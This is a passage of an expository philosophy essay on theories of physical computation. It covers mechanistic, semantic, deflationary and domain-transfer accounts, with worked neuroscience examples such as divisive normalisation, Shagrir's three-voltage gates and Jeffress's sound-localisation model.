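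Marcin Miłkowski, who defends his own mechanistic account, argues that a purely computational explanation is never complete because it describes only one level of a mechanism's organisation. A full explanation also has to show how the materials carry out the computation and how the mechanism fits into its surroundings. The rules for binary addition don't explain why the adder fails when it overheats, or what it is doing in a cash register. Brun and colleagues report that William Bechtel similarly advises scientists to look "down" to a mechanism's parts and also "up" to its context.

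### Dividing by the neighbours

David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned this view of explanation into a test for models in neuroscience. Under their test, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities or properties of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. A model that fails the test only redescribes the phenomenon, even if it predicts it very well.

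Craver applied this standard to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for how a neuron's permeability to sodium and potassium changes when it fires. According to Craver, the equations summarised data, and neuroscientists could explain the firing only once they had discovered the ion channels in the cell's membrane.

Divisive normalisation is a good test of the view, because neuroscientists regard it as one of the brain's standard computations. In 1992 David Heeger used it to model cells in the cat's visual cortex, and researchers have since found that similar equations fit responses in many other places, including the fruit fly's sense of smell. The idea is that each neuron's response equals its own input divided by the combined input to a pool of neurons around it:

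Rⱼ = γ · Dⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

Here Dⱼ is the input driving neuron j and Rⱼ is its response. The sum runs over every neuron k in the pool, including j. The constant γ is the highest possible response, σ sets how strong the input must be before the response starts to level off, and n is an exponent, often about 2.

Take a pool of two neurons, where A prefers vertical stripes and B prefers horizontal ones. Let γ be 100 spikes per second, σ be 10 and n be 2.

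| Input to A | Input to B | Response of A | Response of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 17 | 67 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 | 79 |

For the top row, A's response is 100 × 100 / (100 + 100), or 50. Doubling the input raises the response only to 80, because the input also appears in the denominator. Adding horizontal stripes reduces A's response from 50 to 17, though A's own input is still 10. Cells in the visual cortex behave in both ways. Their responses level off as contrast increases, and a pattern that wouldn't excite a cell by itself can suppress its response to one that does.

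By Kaplan and Craver's standard, whether the equation explains this behaviour depends on what mechanism carries out the division. Something in the cortex must collect the pool's activity and divide neuron A's response. One proposal is that inhibitory neurons open channels in A's membrane so that current leaks out, which can reduce the input's effect by a proportion instead of a fixed amount. Other proposed mechanisms for the visual cortex include synapses that weaken with use. In the fruit fly, inhibitory cells act on the endings of the smell receptors' fibres and reduce the signal they pass on.

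If nobody knows which mechanism the cortex uses, the equation does not yet meet the standard for the cortex. Piccinini is slightly more lenient. He regards computational models as sketches or schemas of mechanisms, descriptions that leave out some of the parts. On his view, the equation would begin an explanation, since it at least indicates what the missing parts must do.

### Why so many circuits divide

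The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks this misses what is distinctive about computational explanation. Neuroscientists are interested in normalisation partly because so many circuits perform it, apparently by different mechanisms. A description of the fly's synapses won't explain why the cat's cortex also normalises.

Chirimuuta argues that models of this kind often explain by appeal to efficient coding, the idea from information theory that neural systems carry information with little redundancy and make good use of limited resources such as energy. Brun and colleagues present her argument through the Gabor model, which describes the pattern of light to which a cell in the visual cortex responds. The model leaves out the cell's biophysics. On Chirimuuta's view, this is because those details are irrelevant to why a cell with this response pattern would be good at encoding images, not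 because they are unknown.

Chirimuuta makes the same case for normalisation. A neuron's firing rate is limited, but the contrast of what an animal sees varies enormously. In the bottom two rows of the table, the inputs to both neurons rise fourfold, while the responses rise only from 17 and 67 to 20 and 79. The ratio between the responses stays at about one to four, so they still indicate that the horizontal stripes are stronger, and neither neuron reaches its limit. Any circuit with a limited range and widely varying input would benefit from this, whether in a cat or a fly.

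Chirimuuta adds that efficient-coding explanations meet a standard that mechanists accept. James Woodward proposed that a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Efficient coding does this. For example, we would expect an animal's visual system to normalise less if its ancestors had lived where contrast hardly varied.

Mechanists can reply that they never required every detail. In 2020, Craver and Kaplan denied that their requirement implies that a model always improves with added detail, as critics had claimed. A single abstract description, in which some component pools activity and reduces each neuron's response in proportion, could cover both the cat and the fly. Mechanists can also say that efficiency may explain why animals came to have circuits that normalise, but not how any circuit does it.

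Chirimuuta herself noted in 2018 that one could count efficient-coding models as mechanistic by including natural selection and development in the mechanism. Brun and colleagues think this uses the word "mechanism" rather too loosely, and it seems better to accept two kinds of explanation. A researcher can't use efficiency to predict what would happen to A's response if she silenced the inhibitory cells, nor can she use those cells to explain why flies and cats have arrived at the same equation. So Kaplan and Craver's requirement is plausible for process models, which are meant to describe the steps that produce a response, but too strict to apply to every explanation that cites a computation.

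### Sheep and goats

Chirimuuta also objects to medium independence. In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Piccinini and the engineer Neal Anderson argue that cognition involves medium-independent computation. Chirimuuta replied in *The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024) that evolution could hardly have produced such computation, because it is wasteful.

In a digital computer, only certain voltage ranges count as 0 and 1, and nothing else about the components matters to the computation. Keeping it that way takes energy, for instance to run fans so that heat doesn't disturb the voltages. Chirimuuta calls the many physical properties that carry no information "wasted". Brains have to conserve energy, so she expects them to use whatever properties their cells happen to have.

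Chirimuuta asks us to imagine sending messages by the positions of sheep on a hillside. We could build paths with electric fences and make the sheep stand where the code requires. This is expensive, but anything that can move along a path could replace the sheep. Or we could let the sheep wander while the sender and receiver slowly adapt their code to how the sheep move. This is cheaper and conveys more, because the terrain, the weather and the sheep's hunger all affect the message. But we couldn't then replace the sheep with goats, which would wander differently. Chirimuuta thinks neural signalling is like the wandering sheep, with no clear boundary between properties that belong to the code and properties that don't, so any abstract description of it will leave out something relevant.

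In their reply, Anderson and Piccinini say that she has confused a computation with its implementation. Every implementation depends on its medium, which determines how much energy each step takes and how much heat it gives off, but this doesn't show that only that medium could carry out the computation. They cite brain-inspired "neuromorphic" hardware, which performs tasks such as image recognition far more efficiently than ordinary digital processors.

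They also give two arguments that neural processes are medium-independent. First, the rate and timing of spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send) are the properties of neural signals that matter most to what the brain does, and many physical systems could have events with the same rate and timing. Second, the brain uses physically similar spikes to encode things as different as light and sound, which suggests that the pattern of the spikes matters rather than their physical makeup.

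The distinction between a computation and its implementation doesn't fully answer Chirimuuta. She claims that no short list of properties captures everything relevant to neural signalling. If she is right, a rule about the rate and timing of spikes could be only roughly true of a brain. But her point about energy doesn't establish this, because a neuron might rely on many chemical details to produce spikes using little energy, while the neurons it signals to respond only to when the spikes arrive. To settle the matter, neuroscientists would have to find out how well they can predict what a circuit does from its spikes alone.

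Others doubt that medium independence can define computation as Piccinini intends. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that the term has two possible meanings and that the account fails on both. On one of them, too many things would count as computing. Miłkowski points out that one can describe even exploding hydrogen by its degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its molecules can move, turn and vibrate. Two molecules of hydrogen and one of oxygen have eighteen, and so do the two molecules of water they become. If such a description makes a process medium-independent, medium independence does not distinguish computation from chemical reactions like this one. Anderson and Piccinini reply that they claim medium independence for computations, which are methods of solving mathematical problems, and not for chemical reactions.

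The philosopher Zoe Drayson raised a difficulty that bears on explanation. If computational vehicles are abstract, they can't be parts of a mechanism, but if they are concrete, they have a particular medium. Piccinini replied that a vehicle is an aspect of something concrete, and that different implementations can share this aspect. The timing of a spike, for instance, is as real as its chemistry and can make a muscle twitch. This seems a reasonable answer, provided that the aspect has the same effects whatever else is true of the spike, which Chirimuuta's sheep example puts in doubt.

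### Where functions come from

Piccinini's account also depends on functions, and philosophers disagree about what those are. He stayed neutral in 2007 but later defined functions as causal contributions to the goals of organisms. A calculator then has its function because it helps people do sums, and a neuron because it helps keep an animal alive. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, describes a more common view, on which functions depend on past selection. On this view, hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it.

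These views disagree about a brain that formed by chance and exactly matched a person's brain. If it were in a living body, its parts would contribute to survival straight away, so on Piccinini's view they would have functions and the brain could compute. On the selection view, its parts would have no functions, because they have no history of selection. It would be strange if psychologists could explain the person's memory by a computation but not the duplicate's, so Piccinini's view seems to suit computational explanation better.

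A system's functions may not determine what it represents, or even which computation it performs. A toad has neural circuitry that makes it snap at small, dark, moving spots, which are usually edible insects where toads live. Philosophers have long argued about whether the circuitry represents a dark spot, an insect or food, since the toad's snapping succeeds on all three readings. Coelho Mollo proposes using functions to determine what a system computes, and then using computation to help explain what it represents. This has some appeal in the toad's case because, whichever reading is right, the circuitry turns patterns of light into a command to snap. But functions may not determine the computation when the same circuit computes AND or OR depending on which voltage one counts as 1. Defenders of the semantic view have emphasized this case.

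Coelho Mollo keeps functions but denies that computation requires representation. Joe Dewhurst would also give up functions that come from selection or organisms' goals. Following Craver, he holds that a mechanism has a function only relative to someone's explanatory perspective. A neuroscientist who wants to know how an animal sees can treat the visual cortex as computing, while one who studies blood flow can ignore this. The physical structure of the cortex still limits which computations they can find there, so Dewhurst doesn't think anyone can find every computation in a rock.

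His version avoids a difficult debate about biology, but miscomputation then depends on perspective too. The adder that answers 2 to 3 + 1 is broken if we are interested in addition, but from another perspective it is working perfectly. Engineers can accept this, since they know what they built the adder for. Piccinini would find it harder to accept, because his first requirement for a theory is that it treat which computation a system performs as a matter of fact.

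### A physical signature

Anderson and Piccinini's book offers a way to exclude the rock without mentioning functions. Their *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* summarises this approach, which they call the robust mapping account. Like other mapping accounts, it starts by matching physical states to computational ones. It also requires physical-computational equivalence, which means that the physical states must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational states they match.

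The "neither more" condition excludes Chalmers's lazy device, which seems to implement a prime-tester because it records every input it has received. Its physical state at any moment reveals the whole history of inputs, and therefore every state the prime-tester has been through. The prime-tester's state reveals much less, since many histories lead to the same state. The device's physical states therefore carry too much information to match the prime-tester's states. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that the book rejects on the same grounds an argument, inspired by Chalmers, that every system performs every computation.

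Kersten also explains how the book grades computational descriptions of a system. A weak description lawfully matches physical states and transitions to computational ones. A robust description also satisfies the equivalence condition, and Anderson and Piccinini think this is enough for implementation. A strong description also requires that someone could use the system to compute. Miłkowski worried that a mechanism too large for anyone to operate would fail this requirement. Anderson and Piccinini agree that it would, but say it could still compute.

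A system that satisfies a robust description bears what Anderson and Piccinini call the physical signature of a computation, even if the system has no function. Several commentators therefore wondered why the mechanistic account was still needed. Miłkowski was perplexed that the book brings it back in a late chapter on the mind. Danielle Williams, writing for The Brains Blog, objected that the book gives two rival answers to the same question, one for computers and another for brains. She also argued that leaving details out of a description of a mechanism never yields a formal computation, which is a different kind of thing.

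Anderson and Piccinini replied that the accounts are complementary. The robust mapping account applies to any system that bears the signature of a given computation, while the mechanistic account covers those that also have the function of performing it. They also think one can get from the mechanism to the formal computation after all, by leaving out the system's materials and finding that the remaining structure fits the definition of a computation.

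Kersten still asks whether the new account makes the old one obsolete, and notes that the book says little about how neuroscientists use computational models. The broken adder suggests that we still need the old account. Because the adder treats every column separately, it could have the signature of that simpler computation, and the signature would not reveal a fault. To explain why the adder gives 2 for 3 + 1, we have to know that its function is to add and that the part that should store the carry has failed.

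## The semantic view: computation as the processing of representations

On the semantic view, the computation a system performs depends at least partly on what its states represent. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir 2022) is a book-length defence of this view. Piccinini, by contrast, allows a machine to compute with strings that represent nothing. A state represents something if it is about that thing, as the reading on a fuel gauge is about the fuel in the tank. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about. Many add that a representation must be able to be wrong, as the gauge is when it shows "half full" and the tank is empty. A gauge or a laptop gets its content from the people who make and use it, but most philosophers think that the content of brain states doesn't depend on an outside interpreter.

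Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", but philosophers who sympathise with it disagree about the role of representation in computation. Fodor used it to separate computers from things like the solar system, which we can describe with equations but which processes no representations. He classified computations by the form of their symbols, so he didn't think content determines which computation a computer performs. Shagrir thinks content matters both to whether a system computes and to which computation it performs. Mark Sprevak also takes content to be essential to computation, but he adds that it can be very simple, so a cell in the visual cortex can represent something without having a sentence-like structure. Michael Rescorla thinks content matters to the computations that cognitive scientists study, but mostly not to those in computer science.

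Philosophers also disagree about whether content affects what a computer does next. Shagrir lists Christopher Peacocke among those who think computation is sensitive to content. Shagrir disagrees, because a calculator would go through the same steps whatever its digits meant. He claims only that content helps determine which computation those steps amount to.

### One gate, two functions

Shagrir's main argument starts from an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. The gate distinguishes three voltage levels: low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To describe it as a logic gate, we have to decide which voltages count as 1.

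| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
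| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If we group the middle level with low, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If we group it with high, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR.

This example is much harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock, because each group is a range of neighbouring voltages and the rules hold for every possible input. The gate therefore implements both functions even on Chalmers's strict definition.

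One can also build larger systems this way. Shagrir describes a second gate whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If only high counts as 1, this gate computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. If middle counts as 1 too, it computes OR. Suppose an engineer sends two high voltages to both gates and reads their outputs side by side. If she counts only high as 1, she reads 10, which is binary for 2, so the pair has added 1 and 1. If she counts middle as 1 too, she reads 11, because both gates are computing OR. Shagrir claims that for any combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), however large, one could build a system that implements it and also implements a different CSA with the same number of gates.

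His argument from this to content has four steps:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at once.
2. When we say which computation a system performs, we may take only one of these automata into account, and in another context we may take a different one into account.
3. So there must be something that determines which automaton counts in a given context.
4. What determines this is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

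To support the second step, Shagrir imagines two people who use different machines to add. One machine also implements the pair of OR gates. We would still say that the two machines perform the same computation, since the extra automaton has nothing to do with adding. If the owner of that machine later used it for a task that needed the two ORs, we would no longer say this. But its circuits wouldn't have changed, so the circuits alone can't determine which automaton counts as the machine's computation.

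What the voltages represent could determine which function a gate computes. If low and middle voltages both represent zero and high voltages represent one, the first gate computes AND. If only low voltages represent zero and the others represent one, it computes OR.

On Shagrir's view, some changes in content leave the computation the same. Suppose the gate belongs to a sensor, and its low and middle outputs represent apples while its high outputs represent oranges. If the low and middle outputs came to represent green things and the high outputs red things, the sensor would still compute AND. The computation would change only if the middle outputs came to represent the same thing as the high ones. His argument therefore depends only on which voltages share a content, and perhaps something other than content could group them just as well.

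### What the gate is connected to

Miłkowski is a mechanist, but in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation* he says a simplified version of this objection seems at first much harder to handle than two others he discusses. Mechanists have answered the objection in two ways.

Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst think the gate computes the three-level function in the first three columns of the table, rather than AND or OR, and that we add the labels 0 and 1 for our own purposes. Shagrir objects that very few devices would then perform the same computation. Suppose a factory makes thousands of sensors that all do their job by computing AND, and an inspector discovers that some of them distinguish a third level of voltage. Most people would say this makes no difference to what the sensors compute, but Coelho Mollo would say it does.

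Dewhurst admits that, taken to its extreme, his argument might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent. He suggests that experts can tell which of a device's properties are relevant to what we want to explain. But this suggestion helps Shagrir, because if the relevant fact about the sensors is that they compute AND, then only one of the automata they implement counts.

Piccinini has a better reply. He accepts that something outside the gate determines which automaton counts, but he thinks the gate's function in the wider system is enough to determine this. Suppose the gate controls an arm that moves only when the output is high. Low and middle outputs then have the same effect, so the gate functions as an AND gate, and we don't have to ask what its voltages represent.

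Shagrir responds by changing the example. Suppose we look more closely and find that the middle output moves the arm a little, while the high output moves it a lot. If only large movements count as moving, the gate computes AND, and if any movement counts, it computes OR. The arm now presents the same problem as the gate. Shagrir also suggests, more tentatively, that scientists will often describe a system's task in terms of content even when they could have described its function instead.

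I expect a mechanist to look further into the system's surroundings. If the arm belongs to an animal and only a large movement brings food to its mouth, there is a reason to group small movements with no movement. This makes the computation depend on the environment, but not yet on representation. A defender of the semantic view also has to explain why the middle voltage represents the same thing as the low one, and many theories of content would answer by citing the same causes and functions. So the gate seems to show that a system's internal workings don't always determine what it computes, but it doesn't show that content must help determine it.

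### Seeing an edge, holding a gaze

The second argument for the semantic view starts from what cognitive scientists want to explain, such as how people see edges and depth. Seeing an edge is a state about something, so proponents argue that an explanation of it must mention edges too. Peacocke similarly argued that a theory of how people come to have perceptions with certain contents must assign related contents to their internal states. Tyler Burge used Marr's theory of vision to argue that content helps determine which computational states a visual system is in.

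An early stage in Marr's theory takes the intensity of light at each point of the retinal image, smooths out the noise, and calculates how sharply the intensity changes from place to place. Suppose the intensities along a line are 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8. Without the smoothing, the calculation adds the values of each point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value, which gives 0, 6, −6, 0 for the four inner points. The result goes from positive to negative where the light jumps from 2 to 8. Marr called such a place a zero-crossing. Someone who knew only the arithmetic could find every zero-crossing, but to understand why this helps an animal avoid walking into a rock, she would also need to know that the numbers correspond to light and that light often changes sharply at the edges of things.

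Shagrir favours examples in which the computation matches a relation in the world. One example is a network in the brainstem that helps to keep the eyes still after they have moved. The eye muscles have to keep pulling to hold the eyes to one side, so they need a lasting signal that specifies the eyes' position. But the signals that reach the network specify velocity. The network converts velocity into position by integration, which means adding up the velocity over time. For instance, if the eyes turn at 200 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second, their position changes by 10 degrees.

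We can write the relation between the eyes' position x and their velocity v as

x(t) = x(0) + ∫ v dt

and the relation between the network's output activity R and its input activity r as

R(t) = R(0) + k ∫ r dt

where k is a constant. If r is proportional to velocity and R to position, then with the right k the network's output will keep in step with the eyes. Shagrir calls this mirroring, because the relation between the network's input and output preserves the relation between what they represent. On his account, a system computes if it implements a formal structure, some of its states represent things in a target domain, and its input-output function mirrors a relation among those things.

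The semantic view accounts well for why integration explains how the network produces a position signal. We could learn from the equation for R alone that the network adds up its input, but not why the total helps to aim the eyes. It is less clear that we need representation to explain this. It may be enough that the input reliably varies with velocity and the output drives the muscles.

### Strings that mean nothing

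Chalmers objects that some machines have no sensible interpretation. If someone wrote the rules of a Turing machine at random, its symbols probably wouldn't stand for anything interesting, but an engineer could still build it. Chalmers thinks that we need an account of what it takes to implement such a machine, and that the same account will cover machines whose symbols have meanings.

Shagrir can accept this, because he agrees that implementation doesn't require content but claims that computing takes more than implementation. Schweizer's *Cognitive Computation sans Representation* gives a better counterexample, much like Piccinini's alphabetizing computer. It describes a simple machine that checks whether strings of meaningless symbols obey the grammar of a formal language. The machine might accept only strings in which every *a* is followed by a *b*. A defender of the semantic view could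 say that the machine's "accept" state represents the string as grammatical, but then we might as well say that a lock represents its key as the right one.

The argument from the gate doesn't help here because, as Shagrir says, it concerns systems whose states have content. He relies on a separate argument to show that all computing systems have such states, namely that representation is what distinguishes laptops and brains from stomachs and rocks. His *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018) also considers systems that implement several automata and whose internal states have no content. He says it is truly indeterminate which computation they perform. Rescorla's mixed view seems to fit these cases better, since it allows that Schweizer's machine computes and that content can still play a role in theories of vision.

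The semantic view creates a circularity for anyone who hopes to explain representation by computation. If a brain state represents an edge because of the computation it takes part in, the brain can't also perform that computation because of what the state represents. Chalmers warned that content is so poorly understood that it needs a foundation itself. Coelho Mollo's plan to use computation to explain what a toad's brain represents would also be circular on this view.

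Shagrir replies that cognitive scientists rarely try to explain content by computation, and that many describe computations in terms of content from the start. One could also explain content by something else, such as causal connections or evolution. This seems right, so the circle is a reason for computational theories of mind to stop trying to explain content by computation, but it doesn't prove that the semantic view is false. Many philosophers will be reluctant to give up that goal, however. Schweizer, for example, thinks that a great attraction of computational theories is that a machine can follow rules without anyone inside it who understands them.

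### Edges, shadows and edgedows

The philosopher Frances Egan develops a middle position in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. She thinks a computational theory specifies a mathematical function and the steps by which a system computes it. She calls talk about edges and other things in the world a gloss, an informal description that serves our purposes.

One of her examples is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory that the brain guides reaching by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is at (10, 5) and a cup is at (30, 25), the difference is (20, 20), which the brain turns into muscle commands. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan points out that a sailor who knows where her ship and a buried treasure lie in relation to her home port can find her course by the same subtraction. The theory explains reaching partly by showing that it involves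 an operation we already understand. In both cases, the inputs and outputs have mathematical content, which means only that we can map them to vectors in a way that captures how the inputs cause the outputs.

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan claims that a mental state need not have any special relation to what it is about, that the same state could have had a different content or none, and that we always attribute content for some practical purpose. One such purpose is to distinguish a system's successes from its mistakes. For example, if we say that a state represents an edge, we can call it mistaken when a shadow causes it.

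A theory needs more than mathematics to explain how an animal sees, so Egan includes an "ecological component", which consists of general facts about the animal's normal environment. For example, sharp changes in light often occur at the edges of objects. She thinks these facts explain why computing Marr's function helps the animal to see, whether or not we call any of its states representations. Her answer also covers the integrator if we add the facts that connect the network's activity with eye movements.

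Egan illustrates the role of the gloss with a story about a device called Visua, which helps creatures on Earth see by responding to edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical device helps the creatures there see by responding to shadows. A textbook author who wants to sell the same book on both planets can't say that the device represents edges or that it represents shadows, so she says that it represents "edgedows", a category that includes both. The new edition sells badly on Earth because readers have to look up in an appendix how edgedows relate to edges. Egan thinks the mathematical theory was equally good on both planets, and that the author was only choosing a convenient way to present it.

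Wolfgang, a reader of Egan's summary, objected that content comes in earlier than this, because a scientist must already have described the animal as seeing something or catching prey to find out which facts about the environment matter. Egan agreed that scientists use content to describe what they want to explain, but denied that the explanation must use it too. She seems right, since chemists can explain why water is wet without supposing that its molecules are wet. But Wolfgang's point shows that our interests affect which facts we include in the ecological component, and Egan accepts that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic.

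Egan also deals with deviant implementations like Putnam's rock by appealing to the ability that a computation is supposed to explain. In *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* (2012), she argues that cognitive scientists start with a system that can do something, such as see or add, and ask which computation would explain how, rather than starting with a computation and looking for things that implement it. A rock has no such ability, so even if it implements addition, there is nothing for the addition to explain. She adds that other parts of the system must be able to use the computation. If some microscopic states of a rock happened to follow the rules of addition, people still couldn't tell those states apart, so they couldn't use the rock as a calculator. Neurons probably can't respond to such tiny differences either.

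This answer works well for rocks, but Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that it doesn't work for gates. He takes a simpler gate, which has two voltage levels and outputs high voltage if either input is high, and connects it to an arm with touch sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. In one arrangement, a touch produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so the arm moves when either side is touched. We would explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. In the other, a touch produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm. The output is low only when both inputs are low, so the arm moves only when both sides are touched, and we would say that the same gate computes AND to explain this.

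Neither description is deviant, since each explains something the arm can do. Shagrir thinks the correct description depends on what the voltages represent. If he is right and content is only a gloss, then the mathematical function is also partly a gloss, which would undermine Egan's claim that computational structure is real.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan says that the difference between the arrangements is causal. She thinks that once we know which voltages the gate receives and how it responds to them, content has nothing left to determine. This is convincing for the arm, because we can describe both arrangements completely without saying what any voltage represents. But it is hard to reconcile with her claim that a mechanism computes the same mathematical function wherever we put it, so that Marr's filter would compute its function even as part of an ear. The gate computes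 OR in one arm and AND in the other, so at least sometimes the function depends on how the mechanism is connected. Egan could say that the gate's real function is the one defined over voltages, but then the theory would no longer include AND and OR, which explained the arm's movements.

### Two minds in one brain

Shagrir also uses simultaneous implementation to argue against computational sufficiency. Suppose that anything that implements a certain enormous CSA has a mind, and that someone builds a system that implements it with gates that have three voltage levels. If we group the voltages differently, the same system implements another CSA of the same size. If this CSA is also sufficient for a mind, the system has two minds, and both depend on the same voltages in the same places. In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012), Shagrir argues that Chalmers's theory of implementation does not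 rule out that the laws of nature allow such a system.

The two minds could even be of the same kind but in different states. Another of Shagrir's gates has a high output if both inputs are high, a low output if either is low, and a middle output otherwise. It computes AND under both groupings. When both inputs are at the middle level, they count as two zeros under one grouping and two ones under the other.

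Shagrir's construction doesn't guarantee that the second automaton would be suitable for a mind. The groupings also limit which pairs of automata are possible, since any output that counts as 1 when only high counts as 1 must still do so when middle counts as 1 too. But his argument only requires that the second automaton could be suitable, and nothing in Chalmers's definition rules that out. Chalmers can't use content to discard one of the automata, since on his view implementing the right one is sufficient for a mind whether or not anybody would cite it in an explanation.

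Shagrir thinks the possibility of two minds causes three problems. First, it creates difficulties about knowledge. For instance, if one mind controlled the body's speech, we might have no way of discovering the other. Second, two different minds would share a single physical state, which threatens the principle that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Third, a psychologist who found a computation sufficient for a mind might not have found the mind she was studying, which casts doubt on whether sufficiency can be a foundation for cognitive science.

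Chalmers could naturally reply that such a system would have two minds. He accepts that one object can implement many computations, and the thesis of computational sufficiency allows an object to have more than one mind. Two minds sharing a brain in this way would be strange, but the physical facts could still determine all the mental ones, because any exact physical copy of the brain would have the same two minds.

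## Richmond's account: computation as a borrowed set of tools

In *How Computation Explains*, Andrew Richmond tries to say why computational explanations succeed without saying what a computer is. Chalmers, Piccinini and Shagrir, by contrast, all think a theory of computational explanation has to say what makes a physical system compute, though they disagree about the answer. Richmond posted a first version of the paper in September 2022 and a revised one in March 2024. His page at the University of Otago lists the published paper in *Mind & Language* (volume 40, issue 1, 2025).

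Richmond calls the usual method the Metaphysical Approach. Its supporters notice that cognitive scientists explain a great deal by describing what the brain computes. They assume that these explanations work by attributing a property to the brain, such as being a computer or performing a certain computation. If so, nobody can fully understand the explanations without knowing what that property is, so philosophers have to look for a definition. Richmond thinks the assumption about the property is premature.

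Some neuroscientists are also impatient with the search. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that people who call the brain a computer are either comparing it to a laptop, which is a poor metaphor, or saying that it implements a universal Turing machine, which is true but uninformative. In a talk that year, Richmond called the question of whether the brain is a computer "taxonomic" and said that neuroscience is not mainly about taxonomy. But he doesn't think we can dismiss the question, because even if the brain is a computer only metaphorically, the metaphor has been among the most productive in recent science, and someone should explain why.

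### Pit crews and traffic jams

Richmond thinks computational explanation is a case of domain transfer, in which people take tools, strategies or concepts developed for one purpose and use them for another. For example, hospital teams that move patients from surgery to intensive care have borrowed routines from Formula One pit crews. A pit crew can change four tyres in seconds because each member has one job and knows when to do it. A team moving a patient along with a ventilator and several drips needs similar coordination. We can understand why the routine helps by knowing how it works and what the hospital wants, without defining a racing car.

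Engineers have similarly used fluid dynamics to study traffic jams, and researchers have used epidemiology to study disinformation. They don't assume that traffic is literally a fluid or that a false rumour is a virus.

A process model describes the steps that produce a behaviour, but it need not put its target in any special category. A model written in calculus can describe the process a falling stone goes through, and nobody concludes that the stone is a "calculizer". So computational models in cognitive science aren't different just because they are process models. This doesn't yet show that computational explanation is an ordinary domain transfer. For that, Richmond has to say what the borrowed tools do for cognitive science.

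### Two needs

Cognitive scientists want to explain abilities such as telling faces apart or finding the way home, and mostly look for the explanation in the causal structure of the brain. Richmond thinks they therefore need a language or formalism that can describe this structure at a suitable level of detail. They also need conceptual resources, meaning ideas that help them ask good questions about the structure and connect it with those abilities. A powerful formalism may not be enough. The equations of particle physics might describe a brain very well in many respects, but it would be hard to use them even to say what memorising a list of words is.

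He argues that the computing disciplines (the science, engineering and programming of computers) meet both needs. Their formalisms include Turing machines, automata, artificial neural networks and wiring diagrams. Their concepts include efficiency (the resources a procedure uses) and recurrence (a network's later activity feeding back into its earlier stages). He treats an explanation as computational if cognitive scientists generally do, rather than defining the term in advance.

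### Finding a sound

Richmond mentions sound localisation only briefly, but it illustrates all of these tools well. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. Suppose the ears are 20 centimetres apart and sound travels at 340 metres per second. If a distant source is at an angle θ to the right of straight ahead, and we ignore the way sound bends around the head, it reaches the left ear later by

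Δt = d · sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the ears and c is the speed of sound. For a source at 30 degrees, the sound travels an extra 10 centimetres, which takes about 0.29 milliseconds. For a source directly to the right, the delay is 0.59 milliseconds, the longest possible. A brain that could measure the delay could work out the direction, apart from confusing some sounds in front with sounds behind.

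In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for the brain to do this. In his model, each cell in a row of detectors receives a signal from both ears and responds most strongly when the two signals arrive together. The nerve fibres from the right ear vary in length from detector to detector, so they delay the signal by different amounts. The table shows what happens when a sound comes from 30 degrees to the right.

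| Delay added to the right ear's signal | Gap between the signals at the detector | Direction the detector responds to best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.29 ms | straight ahead |
| 0.15 ms | 0.14 ms | 15 degrees right |
| 0.29 ms | 0 ms | 30 degrees right |
| 0.42 ms | 0.13 ms | 45 degrees right |

The detector with the delay of 0.29 milliseconds responds most strongly, so the animal turns 30 degrees to the right.

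A real detector is a living cell with a membrane and thousands of ion channels, but Jeffress's model describes only how the cell's response depends on the gap. Richmond calls this functional abstraction, picking out the aspect of a part that captures its contribution to the behaviour of the whole. Engineers do the same when they call a strong current in a wire 1 and a weak one 0, and ignore every other difference. Richmond admits that any mathematical description of a physical system leaves things out. He prefers computational formalisms because we already know so much about them, including how many steps a procedure takes, how well it handles larger inputs and how much accuracy it gives up for speed.

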